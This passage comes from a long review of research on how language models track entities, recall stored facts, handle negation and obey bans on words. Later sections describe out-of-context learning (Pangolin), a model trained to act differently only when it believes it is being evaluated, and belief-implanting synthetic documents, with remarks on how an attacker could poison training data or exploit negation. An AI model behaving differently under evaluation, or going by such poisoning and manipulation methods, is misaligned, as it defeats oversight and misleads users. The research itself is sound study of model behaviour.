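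Long texts make retrieval harder. When the researchers put a total of about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the pairs, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied more on the positional one. But for pairs in the first half of the list, except the first, the model had almost no usable information about position. The researchers suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of a long text. If the model kept a complete card for each entity, retrieval should not get worse just because the entity came eighth out of twenty.

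### The box task

In the lists and stories so far, nothing moves from one place to another, so a model can answer by finding one statement and repeating part of it. Texts in which things change could provide the strongest evidence for the record view, because they may not state the current state anywhere.

The standard test comes from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). A text describes seven boxes with up to three objects in each, and then gives up to twelve operations, such as "Move the book into Box 2". The model has to complete a sentence like "Box 2 contains". It gets credit only if it names every object in the box and no others. The objects are ordinary things that could be in any box, so general knowledge doesn't help, and no operation simply empties a box.

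They designed the task this way because they had found problems in Li and colleagues' beaker experiment. In most cases, the beaker's contents never changed. In many others, the beaker ended up empty, often because of an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker", which gives the result regardless of what was in the beaker before. These easy cases made up 87.6% of the total, and the probes were right on 86.8% of them. On the rest, where the answer depended on both the starting contents and the later steps, the probes were right 3.1% of the time.

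That removes most of the evidence for updated records in the beaker texts. Kim and Schuster see similar problems in the study's other experiments. The editing experiment, for example, also used instructions to drain a beaker, so the decoder could have relied on a representation of the instruction rather than of a state the model had computed.

In 2023, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 failed the box task except on boxes whose contents had not changed. Only the GPT-3.5 models, which had been trained on code as well as text, could follow the changes. When there have been no operations on a box, a model can answer by copying from the opening description, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reported accuracy by the number of operations on the box.

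### Whether models update the boxes as they read

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used the box task to address the disagreement about timing. If a model updates every box as it reads, a vector near the end of the text should contain the states of all seven boxes. If it gathers information only when asked, the vector should contain the state of the box in the question and not much about the others.

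They trained linear probes on the vector at the final word of "Box 1 contains the". For each of 100 objects, a global probe predicted which box the object was in, if any. A local probe predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the phrase. Most of the 100 objects are absent from any given text, so a probe could score well by always predicting "not present". The researchers therefore also scored the probes on just the objects that the text mentions.

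On those objects, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B scored below 0.3 in every layer, while the local probes reached nearly 0.9. Part of this gap comes from different chance levels, since guessing would score about 0.12 on the global question and 0.5 on the local one. Still, if the vector had contained the state of the whole scene, the global probes should have scored far above 0.3. Other probes detected with high accuracy whether the text had mentioned an object at all, so the vector did contain information about the rest of the text, but not organized by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

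A model could also store each box's contents at the place where the text last changed them. Tang and colleagues looked for this with probes at the box number in each operation, such as the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1". In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found 29% of the objects in the box at that point, and only 13% of their predictions were correct. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. Probes at the last word of the question did much better, with 63% and 57% in CodeLlama-13B.

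Another possibility was that the model applies the operations only after the question appears, one at a time and in order, as the vector passes through the layers. In that case, probes should detect the box's earlier states in earlier layers. They detected earlier and final states at about the same depth, which suggests that the model collects all the relevant operations at once.

The researchers also traced how an added object gets into the answer. An instruction to put a watch into Box 1 works much like a line of the opening description. Some attention heads link the watch to the box as the model reads, and others at the end of the text use the box number to find the watch and copy the word. The heads that make the link are mostly different for the two kinds of sentence, but they do the same job. (Removal works differently, through a mark on the removed object.)

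### Swapping two boxes

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models had little reason to update anything, because every operation names the object it affects. A swap is a harder case, because "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" names no objects. Even there, the models that Oh and Demberg studied kept the original pairings and redirected the search. If Box R has tag 0 and Box S has tag 1, this amounts to exchanging the tags when the question comes:

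```
ρ(0) = 1     ρ(1) = 0     ρ(k) = k for every other box
```

A question about Box R then leads to tag 1, and so to the sock that the text originally put in Box S.

The path of the information through the model fits this account. Information about "sock" went straight from the word's original mention to the end of the text, in the later layers. If the model had updated Box R at the swap, that information should have reached the answer through Box R's new contents. Information about which boxes had been swapped took a separate route, through the words of the swap instruction and the question.

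Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads that do this in Gemma2-9B. They found that 38 of the 672 heads were enough for most of the task. When they replaced the output of all the other heads with averages, the model still got 0.89 of the answers right, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for the same number of heads chosen at random. Circuits of 40 to 83 heads did almost as well in Gemma3-12B and Llama3.1-8B. In Llama3.2-3B, 42 heads matched the full model, but the full model scored only 0.71.

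One group of these heads selects the place to read from. The researchers copied the group's attention pattern (how strongly each head attends to each word) without copying what the heads read there. A pattern from a text whose answer was in the first pair raised the score of "rabbit", the object in the original text's first pair, by 6.79. As a control, they used a pattern from a text with the same arrangement but a different answer, "egg". This raised the score of "egg" by only 0.26, so the pattern carried a location rather than the word itself.

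Most of the experiments used three boxes and one swap. The flow of information looked the same with more boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap. But nobody has shown that redirecting the search would be enough for a long series of swaps, which the model would have to combine in the right order.

### What a defender of the record view can reply

Some of the evidence that models look entities up when asked is also evidence that they prepare information as they read. In the story about the drinks, the vector at "coffee" already contains the numbers of Carla and the cup before the question appears. So the model stores the person, container and drink together in one place as it reads, which is a record of a single fact. The experiments are evidence against a record that collects many facts about an entity and changes as the text goes on.

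The case against even that kind of record depends on where Tang and colleagues placed their probes. Heim's listener has a separate card for each individual, and a model with separate records would not need to copy all seven onto the last word of a question about one box. The probes at the box numbers are a fairer test, but the researchers trained them only on the final layer, where a vector mainly serves to predict the next word. Ordering IDs and addresses were clearest in the middle layers, so the probes could have missed a record there.

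The models also did badly at the task. The probing experiments gave them no worked examples, and without these Llama-3.1-70B listed the exact contents of a box only 28.8% of the time after a single operation on it. Two worked examples raised this to 91.3%, but the researchers didn't probe the model in that condition. CodeLlama-13B, the source of the main results, was right 5.1% of the time, partly because it seldom recognized that a box was empty. It wasn't guessing, since it often got the first object right and then left out others, but probing a model that usually fails to track the boxes is a poor way to find out whether models keep records of them.

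The box task may also be too unlike ordinary reading. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, point out that people would find it hard without pen and paper. They instead used short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves things between a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer. People who read these under time pressure located an object correctly 75.3% of the time when they had to name the place, and 79.3% when they could choose between two places. When given two choices, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was already about as accurate as people, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B made hardly any mistakes. Replacing the objects' names with made-up words such as "pothlard" changed accuracy by no more than three points, so the models weren't relying on where such things usually go.

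These results show that the ability is more widespread than the box task suggested. They don't establish how the models do it, as Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge. A model could find the last sentence in which the key was moved and repeat the place mentioned there.

The restriction to "only when asked" may also matter less in ordinary text than in these experiments, because a pronoun can prompt a look-up just as a question does. To make sense of "It is blue", a model has to find the boat, and the result then becomes part of the vectors at "it" and "blue", where later words can use it. If this happened at every mention, a look-up model would build up something like a record of any entity mentioned repeatedly, while entities mentioned only once would have only their marks. This is speculation, and the weak results at the box numbers count against it, since each box number is a new mention of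 a box.

Models that write out their reasoning can also write down the current contents of each box after each step, so they only have to look up the latest line. Tang and colleagues think this is why step-by-step reasoning helps on the task. Their explanation provides little evidence about what a model holds when it reads a document without writing out its reasoning.

A better test would use ordinary stories and a model that understands them well. It would probe the middle layers at the latest mention of each entity, before any question is asked. If both probing and editing succeeded there, they would provide the evidence for the record view that the beaker and box experiments haven't.

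## The view that a name mainly retrieves stored knowledge

A model could have learned nothing in training about most of the people and objects in the experiments so far, such as the sock in Box S. But many names in ordinary text refer to things it did learn about. When a model reads "Napoleon had a boat", it gets one fact about Napoleon from the text and already has many from training. On the stored-knowledge view, most of what a model associates with such a name is stored in its weights, and the model uses the name to retrieve it. The model wouldn't have to keep these facts from one sentence to the next, because it could retrieve them again whenever the name appeared.

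### How a name brings up facts

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 sentences for each model, all of which it completed correctly, and found three steps:

1. In the early layers, the feed-forward steps add facts about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name.
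2. The other words, here "is owned by", pass information about the relation to the end of the sentence.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads use the relation to pull the right fact, "Apple", out of the vector at the name.

The facts gather at the last token because only there has the model read the whole name.

To see what the vector at a name contains, the researchers converted it into a ranking of words, the same way a model converts its final vector into a prediction. For Joe Montana, the top words in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". They checked the top 50 words for each subject against Wikipedia paragraphs about it. The share that matched rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The initial vectors of the name's tokens contain little of this information, since averaging them gave a share of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. When the researchers switched off the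 early feed-forward steps in GPT-2, ten layers at a time, the share fell by about 88%. Switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

In the third step, attention heads extract the answer. Stopping the last word from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Just before a head extracted the answer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's vector, so the heads do more than copy the top word. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, a head's own weights also linked the name to the answer, so facts aren't stored only in the feed-forward steps.

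The vector at "Montana" is more like one of Heim's cards than a binding ID is, because it collects many facts about one person in one place. But it contains these facts before the text has said anything about him.

Later work found a similar process in other models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early feed-forward steps matter most in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention. If the name is the key to stored knowledge, models should recall less when a text refers to an entity only indirectly. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found this in five languages and several families of open models, although the drop was smaller in larger models. The common names in that study caused no consistent bias, which suggests that a name must be distinctive to have much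 effect.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Models also represent whether they have anything stored under a name. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild each of a model's activation vectors from only a few directions in a long list. If a direction is active only on texts that share something, such as a famous name, researchers treat it as a feature that represents what the texts share.

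Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active at the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was active for LeBron James, San Francisco and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for the nonexistent player "Wilson Brown", for "Turquoise Submarine", and for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Such features separated known from unknown names most clearly in the middle layers, and Llama 3.1 8B had similar ones. For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often.

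To test what the features do, the researchers added them to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made it decline much less often, while adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also strong, since the added vectors were about twice as long as the vectors they changed.

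The features seem to control whether the model retrieves stored facts about a name. The unknown-entity feature made the heads that extract facts attend less to the name, even a famous one, and the known-entity feature made them attend more.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining to answer appears to be the default. "Can't answer" features are active whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar entities suppress them. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". Asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognize, it apologizes and says it has no record of him. When the researchers turned up the familiar-entity features on the Batkin question, the model named a sport seemingly at random, in some cases chess. However,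 turning up the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but can't retrieve the fact requested. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it named a famous deep learning paper he didn't write. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Some of the familiar-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. So Karpathy's name was familiar enough to turn off the default, and the model made a plausible guess because it hadn't retrieved a paper he wrote.

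### When the name and the text disagree

If stored knowledge dominates, a model should sometimes stick to it even when the text says something else. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested this by swapping names. One question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage says that it declared war on Germany. The researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" throughout the passage, and the model still answered "Germany". They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and measured the result with a memorization ratio:

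```
memorization ratio = old answers / (old answers + new answers)
```

"Old answers" repeat the original, and "new answers" follow the changed passage. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither, which were common.

For a T5 model trained on Google's Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. On the first two groups of questions, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The model was also more likely to accept a changed answer if the new name belonged to a more famous person.

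The 1.5% figure suggests that when the model gave an answer that contradicted the passage, it was mainly one it had been trained to give. The whole question, rather than any name in it, may therefore have prompted the answer, so this is weaker evidence that names retrieve stored knowledge than it first appears.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, give an example in which the names are clearly the cue. GPT-3.5 was asked whether the text "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" describes Gates as a founder or a visitor. It chose "founder", which is true of Gates but isn't what the sentence says. This is an example of entity bias, which *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a prediction that changes with the name alone, although the text contains enough to settle the answer.

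In a larger test, Wang and colleagues put pairs of names into sentences that express a different relation from the original one. When they replaced the names with bare placeholders, the memorization ratio fell to zero, so the names had been causing the memorization errors. But the model then scored only 37.9 out of 100 on the task, compared with 71.8 when each placeholder came with a list of similar names. A name also provides information the model needs about what kind of thing the name refers to.

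The wording of the question also matters. In a reading test with swapped answers, GPT-3.5's share of exact answers rose by between 18.7 and 21.5 percentage points when the prompt presented the passage as something "Bob said" and asked for Bob's opinion. The model could evidently use the passage all along, and the plain question had led it to answer from memory.

In newer results, the text more often overrides the model's stored knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of these results. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that supported a wrong answer, instead of swapping a name, and models followed the passage 96% of the time. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on tasks that require stored knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a highly plausible passage contradicted that knowledge. So a famous name gives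 a capable recent model limited protection against a believable false text.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that how changeable a fact is predicts better than fame whether a model will keep it when a text contradicts it. Models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute, although a newer text is most likely to be right about these facts.

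The parts of a model that favor text or memory don't seem to be fixed either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that "context heads" and "memory heads" could switch roles on the ParaConflict benchmark after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Conflicts are also hard to test because a passage conflicts with a model's knowledge only if the model has that knowledge. The older ConflictQA benchmark relies on answers GPT-4 gave when the benchmark was built, and newer models may answer differently. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) therefore samples five answers to every question from each of its five models, and tests a model only on facts it has shown it knows.

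### Pangolin

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, attached new knowledge to names by fine-tuning GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots. One, Pangolin, answers in German, and another, Aardvark, responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The training text contained no examples of either chatbot doing this. The researchers then gave the model a question in English, told it to answer as Pangolin, and checked whether the reply was in German.

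After training on 300 copies of each description, average accuracy across the seven chatbots was at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, accuracy was 17%. In a harder version of the test, the prompt mentioned only the fictional company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from training. The best model scored 9%, although with one prompt GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. Even the smallest models learned to repeat the descriptions, so the difficulty was acting on them.

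When two made-up news sources described the chatbots differently, GPT-3 learned to repeat the more reliable source's version 92% of the time, even when that source had been right in only three-quarters of the training examples. Anyone trying to poison a model's knowledge of a name with false descriptions therefore has to contend with better sources' descriptions of it.

Stored descriptions can also influence later training. The researchers rewarded LLaMA-7B for positive film reviews, and gave it a much larger reward for replying in German, which the prompt didn't mention. A model that had read about Pangolin soon replied in German 88% of the time, while a model that had not read about it never found the larger reward. Afterwards the first model tended to use German under other chatbots' names too, so the behavior no longer depended on the name Pangolin.

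*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains the Pangolin result by treating an AI assistant as a character that the model portrays. The model learns what Pangolin is like from the descriptions, as it learns about real and fictional people from other texts, and then plays the part. The paper cites a similar result from Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained Llama Nemotron on documents that described it as adding type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code only during evaluations. After this training, the model added type hints when the prompt indicated that it was being evaluated.

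Berglund and colleagues also found that a model can retrieve a description from a name without being able to retrieve the name from the description. After fine-tuning on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model given "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called" didn't continue with Smith's name. A discourse referent works in both directions, so a listener who has heard the first sentence can go from the name to the office or from the office to the name.

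### A name the model has never seen

The three views differ in what they predict for a new name. Suppose a story is about an invented person, Oswin Tarrel. On the record view, the model creates a record for Tarrel as it would for Napoleon, and adds what the story says. On the look-up view, it marks the words in the same way for both. Neither view gives a reason to expect the model to follow Tarrel's story less well than one about Napoleon. On the stored-knowledge view, "Tarrel" retrieves almost nothing, so the model must rely on the text. It should do worse on anything the text leaves out, and it should accept surprising statements about Tarrel more easily because it has no stored knowledge of him to contradict them.

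The evidence favors the first two views for facts that the text states. Llama2-7B numbered the boxes the same way whatever their letters, and models that followed objects around a room did almost as well when the objects had made-up names. The stored-knowledge view does better for facts that the text leaves out, as the refusals and guesses about Michael Batkin show. But even an unknown name can provide some information about what kind of thing it refers to, since "Michael" activated a feature for first names in Haiku.

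It's hard to measure how much familiarity contributes, because famous and invented names usually appear in different texts. *MemoReason* (2026) builds factual and fictitious versions of a document from the same template, so that the structure and the logic of the questions stay the same. If a model does much better on the factual version, it was relying partly on recall rather than on reading the document.

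## Whether every mention creates a referent

"Ben has no car" mentions a car without introducing one. On the record view, a model should keep no record of a car that a later "it" could refer to. On the look-up view, "car" is a word like any other in the text, so the model could link "it" to "car" unless it has also marked "car" as negated. On the stored-knowledge view, the word should retrieve the model's stored information about cars, whether or not Ben has one.

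### Testing reference through probabilities

Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on examples like Karttunen's. These models only continue text, so they compared the probabilities of different continuations. "Michael baked a cake" can continue with "and it was the best thing at the picnic". A model that keeps track of referents should give that continuation a lower probability after "Michael didn't bake a cake", because there is no cake for "it" to refer to.

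Comparing the two probabilities directly can mislead. After each context, the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one. If almost every text continued "Michael baked a cake" with "for his mother", the picnic would be unlikely after that sentence even though it makes sense. Schuster and Linzen therefore added a control that fits both contexts, "and it's not a big deal", and calculated how the probability divides between the two:

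```
share(context) = P(picnic | context) / (P(picnic | context) + P(no big deal | context))
```

The share should be higher after "baked" than after "didn't bake", and it was for almost all of the 16 items. The models did about as well with "wants to bake" and "failed to bake". They were at chance with "I doubt that Michael baked a cake", but people were inconsistent on these items too. After "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", many people chose "It is very noisy at night", presumably as a reason for the doubt.

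A model could pass this test just by learning that "it" seldom refers to a thing after a negated sentence. The second experiment therefore puts an affirmative and a negated clause in one context, as in "Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat." The context is the same whether the next sentence is "The shirt is blue" or "The hat is blue", so the test needs no control.

People almost always chose the shirt. Most of the models beat chance, but their choices depended on how the sentence was arranged. The researchers swapped the two nouns and the order of the two clauses to make four versions of each item. GPT-3 got all four right for only about half of the items with negation. The smallest GPT-2 model favored the same noun in all four versions 52.3% of the time, as if who found what made no difference to its choice.

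The models also made such mistakes in their own writing. Given "Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag", GPT-3 continued, "The bag is not stuffed." For both GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2, an annotator found references in about a fifth of cases to something the text had never introduced.

### New and old entities in activations

Probes can test what a model has recorded at the noun itself, which probabilities can't show. Loáiciga, Beyer and Schlangen (2022), in *New or Old?*, trained probes on an older model, Transformer-XL, to decide whether a mention in a real document introduces a new entity or refers to an old one. The probes reached an F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, of 0.89 for new entities and 0.84 for old ones. Probes on word vectors that ignore context reached at most 0.81 and 0.68 on the same mentions, so the model had added information from the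 context.

A probe given only the mention's vectors did about as well as one also given the preceding text. The model had therefore already stored at the mention whether the entity was new, which Heim's listener needs to know before choosing a card. But when the probe had to find the entities in the sentence as well as label them, its score fell as low as 0.51.

The corpus labels only mentions that refer to something, so "car" in "Ben has no car" has no label. A probe trained on it learns to distinguish first mentions from later ones, but not to distinguish a first mention that introduces a referent from one that doesn't.

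### Two dogs

Zhu and Frank (2024), in *LIEDER*, looked for the cause of GPT-3's uneven results by testing four rules separately:

- Existence: "the dog" needs a dog that the text has introduced.
- Uniqueness: "the dog" needs there to be only one.
- Plurality: "the dogs" needs more than one.
- Novelty: each use of "a dog" introduces a new dog.

Their contexts mention a dog twice, and each context allows different continuations:

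| Context | "The dog is very cute" | "The dogs are very cute" |
|---|---|---|
| John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog. | fits | doesn't fit |
| John doesn't own a dog but Mark owns a dog. | fits | doesn't fit |
| John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too. | doesn't fit | fits |
| John doesn't own a dog and Mark doesn't own a dog either. | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |

Zhu and Frank tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and two GPT models. All seven did almost perfectly on existence, nearly always assigning "The dog is very cute" a higher probability when one man owned a dog than when neither did. They also did well on plurality.

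The models did poorly when both men owned a dog. Only Llama 3 70B beat chance at assigning "The dog is very cute" a higher probability after the first context in the table than after the third. People rated the first context better for 75% of items. Either the models hadn't learned that "the dog" requires a single dog, or they didn't represent two different dogs.

Zhu and Frank favor the second explanation. When only one man owned a dog, the models strongly preferred "the dog" to "the dogs", which Zhu and Frank take as evidence that the models have learned the uniqueness rule. That argument is weak, because the plurality rule alone would exclude "the dogs". Their better evidence is that accuracy rose when the text said that Mark owned "a different dog".

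A reader who opens a new card for each "a dog" shouldn't need the word "different" to tell two dogs apart. A model that finds referents by matching words might need it, since the same word describes both dogs. The result therefore fits the look-up view better, but it isn't decisive, because models can also distinguish items in a list by their order and could have done so here.

The models also preferred to refer to a dog introduced in the second clause, which was closer to the continuation. Zhu and Frank found the same preference when they reanalyzed the earlier results for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which may explain why those models' answers changed with the order of the clauses. People also favored the nearer dog for most items, so this preference isn't necessarily a fault.

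### Cows, manuscripts and "in fact"

Negation isn't the only thing that can make a referent inaccessible. In *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also tested "every", conditionals, double negation and "either ... or", all of which matter for the accessibility rule. They measured probabilities in four Llama 3 models and two GPT models. They couldn't access GPT-4o's probabilities, so they asked it which of two texts was more acceptable. They also asked 104 people the same kind of question.

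The table shows how often each group preferred the text that theory allows. Chance is 0.50. The cow texts continue with "It was away on the meadow", or, where noted, with "In fact, it was just away on the meadow".

| Expected preference | Six models | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The farmer owned a cow" over "The farmer didn't own a cow" | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| The same, with "In fact" | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
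| "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" over "The farmer didn't own a cow" | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| The same, with "In fact" | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| "There was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian" over the same text with "and" | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| The same, with "Either" at the start of the "or" text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Adding "in fact" doesn't change whether there is a cow, and it hardly changed people's answers. But it made the six models reverse their preference and favor the text in which the farmer had no cow. Zhu and colleagues suggest that "in fact" tends to occur with double negation, and that it makes the text less coherent after a plain statement such as "The farmer owned a cow". Adding "either" to the "or" sentence also leaves the meaning unchanged, but it raised the models' performance from slightly above chance to perfect.

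These results are also a reason for caution about the method, because the probability of a sentence depends on everything that makes its words likely, not just on reference. A model can give a higher probability to "didn't own a cow. In fact, it was ..." without representing a cow, or to the correct text without representing that there is no cow.

GPT-4o wasn't misled by "in fact", so that failure may have disappeared in stronger models, although asking a model for its opinion is a different test from measuring its probabilities. It had other problems, including with "whenever". "It is a big one" shouldn't be able to follow "Whenever John owns a donkey, he beats it", but GPT-4o chose this version over the acceptable one more than three-quarters of the time. People made the expected choice in 65% of cases. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, which probably handle the simple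 cases easily. The harder ones, such as "whenever" and repeated nouns, haven't been tested on them.

### What "not" does inside a model

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found a candidate for a mark that would keep Ben's car unavailable, something the binding experiments didn't look for. They used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with and without "not". By layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the vector at "amphibian" whether "not" had come before it.

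The middle layers then use this information. Around layer 14, attention brings a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", this makes "solid" more likely. Words related to the whole phrase, such as "solid", were among the most strongly promoted in over 80% of examples. Words related to the thing being negated, such as "gas", were among the most strongly suppressed in only a little over 30%. So the model handles negation mostly by promoting alternatives, and less by suppressing what was negated.

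Later attention layers often undo this work. Six open models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 2, chose the correct answer of two for 92% to 97% of the prompts without "not", but for only 45% to 58% of those with it. They produced sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet adding "not" shifted the probabilities in the right direction at least 95% of the time. When the researchers stopped later layers from bringing in information from other words, starting at whichever layer worked best for each model, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%.

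This failure fits the stored-knowledge view. The models had registered "not", but their learned association between flying things and birds was so strong that it often outweighed the negation. The prompts are about kinds of things rather than individuals, so they don't show whether the mark on "amphibian" would also stop a later "it" from referring to Ben's car.

Similar errors can affect what a model recommends. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026), in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation. The paper also reports that accuracy can change greatly when the same negation is written as a prefix such as "un-" instead of "not". A manipulator could choose the form of denial that a particular model handles worst.

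### Instructions not to mention something

"Do not mention the boat" differs from "Ben has no car" because it presupposes that there is a boat. A listener needs an entry for the boat to obey, so a model should represent it too. But the instruction may also make the model more likely to mention the boat, which *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) calls the Pink Elephant problem.

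In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured how an instruction not to mention a word affects that word's probability in nine open models. In most of them, the word was more probable soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. In Llama 3 8B, 26.7% of attention heads made the forbidden word more likely and 29.7% made it less likely, with the strongest effects of both kinds in the middle layers. But a word that has just appeared tends to become more likely anyway. The researchers also compared these prompts with ones that had no such instruction, but those prompts didn't contain the word either. Neither comparison therefore separates the effect of the ban from the effect of reading the word.

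Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, looked at what a model actually writes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to answer questions in exactly one word without using the most natural answer. One prompt, for example, asks for the capital of France and forbids "Paris". Across 40,000 answers, the chance of a violation followed this formula:

```
P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P0)
```

P0 is the probability of the forbidden word without the ban, and σ converts the result into a probability. With the ban, a word the model would otherwise almost never use appears about 5% of the time, and one it would almost certainly use appears about 45% of the time.

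Most failures happened because the ban didn't lower the word's probability enough. Among words with a P0 of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 when the model obeyed and by only 0.19 when it didn't. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, mostly for words that were unlikely to begin with. So naming a word can make it more likely to appear, but this isn't the usual reason for a failure.

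Forbidding the best one-word answer is an unusually hard test. The game Taboo leaves more room to paraphrase, since a player describes a word without using five related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play it in Italian. Gemma-3-4B produced a valid description for 34.0% of cards when it wasn't told which words to avoid, and for 91.2% when its prompt listed them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% when it could reason first and 72.2% when it couldn't. When the researchers steered Gemma's activations away from the forbidden concepts without naming them, only about 56% of its descriptions were valid.

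In ordinary writing, naming what a model should avoid helps much more than it hurts. The ban is least reliable when the rest of the prompt makes the forbidden word very likely, and a manipulator who controls part of the prompt can make the word likely without contradicting the instruction.

### Training on documents marked as false

A denial in training data, unlike one in a prompt, could affect every later conversation. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents for each of several false claims. One claim was that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another, the notice also identified the false parts.

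The notices weakened the model's belief in blatantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but made little or no difference for more plausible ones. The model could read the notices, since it easily recognized the documents as false when the researchers asked about them. But it apparently didn't apply the notices to what it learned from the documents.

Another kind of label did work. The researchers trained the model on conversations whose instructions said the claims were false and told it to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instructions, the model no longer held the beliefs. They think it had learned a role instead of a fact. The same approach with documents reduced belief but didn't reliably prevent it.

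In these experiments, each document opens with a short notice and then asserts the claim at length. The sentences in a newspaper article that argues against a rumor deny it instead, so the results don't show that models learn false claims from fact-checking. They do show that such a notice is poor protection against data poisoning. An attacker could publish thousands of stories about an invented scandal, mark each one as fiction to satisfy a website's rules, and still teach the scandal to a model trained on them, as long as the scandal was plausible.

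## How long a referent lasts and whether it can be removed

After "Ana has a boat", a text may discuss other people for several pages before it mentions the boat again, or it may say that Ana has sold it. The vectors at the word "boat" don't change in either case, so in one sense the referent lasts. But the model can still fail to find the boat among everything else in the text, or fail to account for its sale.

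### What later words still contain

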